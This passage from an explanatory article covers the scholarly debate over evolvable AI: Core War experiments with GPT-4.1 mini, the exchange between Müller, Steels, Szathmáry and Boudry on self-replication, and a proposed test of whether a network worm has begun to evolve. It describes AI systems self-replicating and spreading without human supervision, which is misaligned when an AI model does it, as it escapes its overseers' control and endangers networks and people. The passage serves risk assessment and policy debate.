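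The best reply is that a model can supply the changes without controlling the outcome. GPT-4.1 mini supplied all the changes in Core War, but its unselected programs rarely won. Selection produced combinations that the model did not generate in one attempt and the researchers did not write. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, notes that evolvable AI could design its own improvements and pass them on, instead of relying on useful accidents. A capable model could therefore speed up evolution, even if selection alone would be too slow to matter.

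The language model and the human author explain the programs reported so far better than evolution does. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) concede much of this in *Reply to Boudry*, where they describe the self-replication seen in current AI systems as "not yet a consequence of evolution". They consider it dangerous because it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

The two sides disagree more about how close the danger is than about policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he rejects precaution as a general argument because delaying a useful technology also has drawbacks. *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, accepts that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

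Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. For a worm, one such test would be to release an early copy and a late copy separately into identical isolated networks, with the same model and without the passwords either had collected. If the late copy consistently spread faster, inherited changes would be the likely reason. If both spread equally well, the worm's ability to spread would be due to the model and the people who built the worm.
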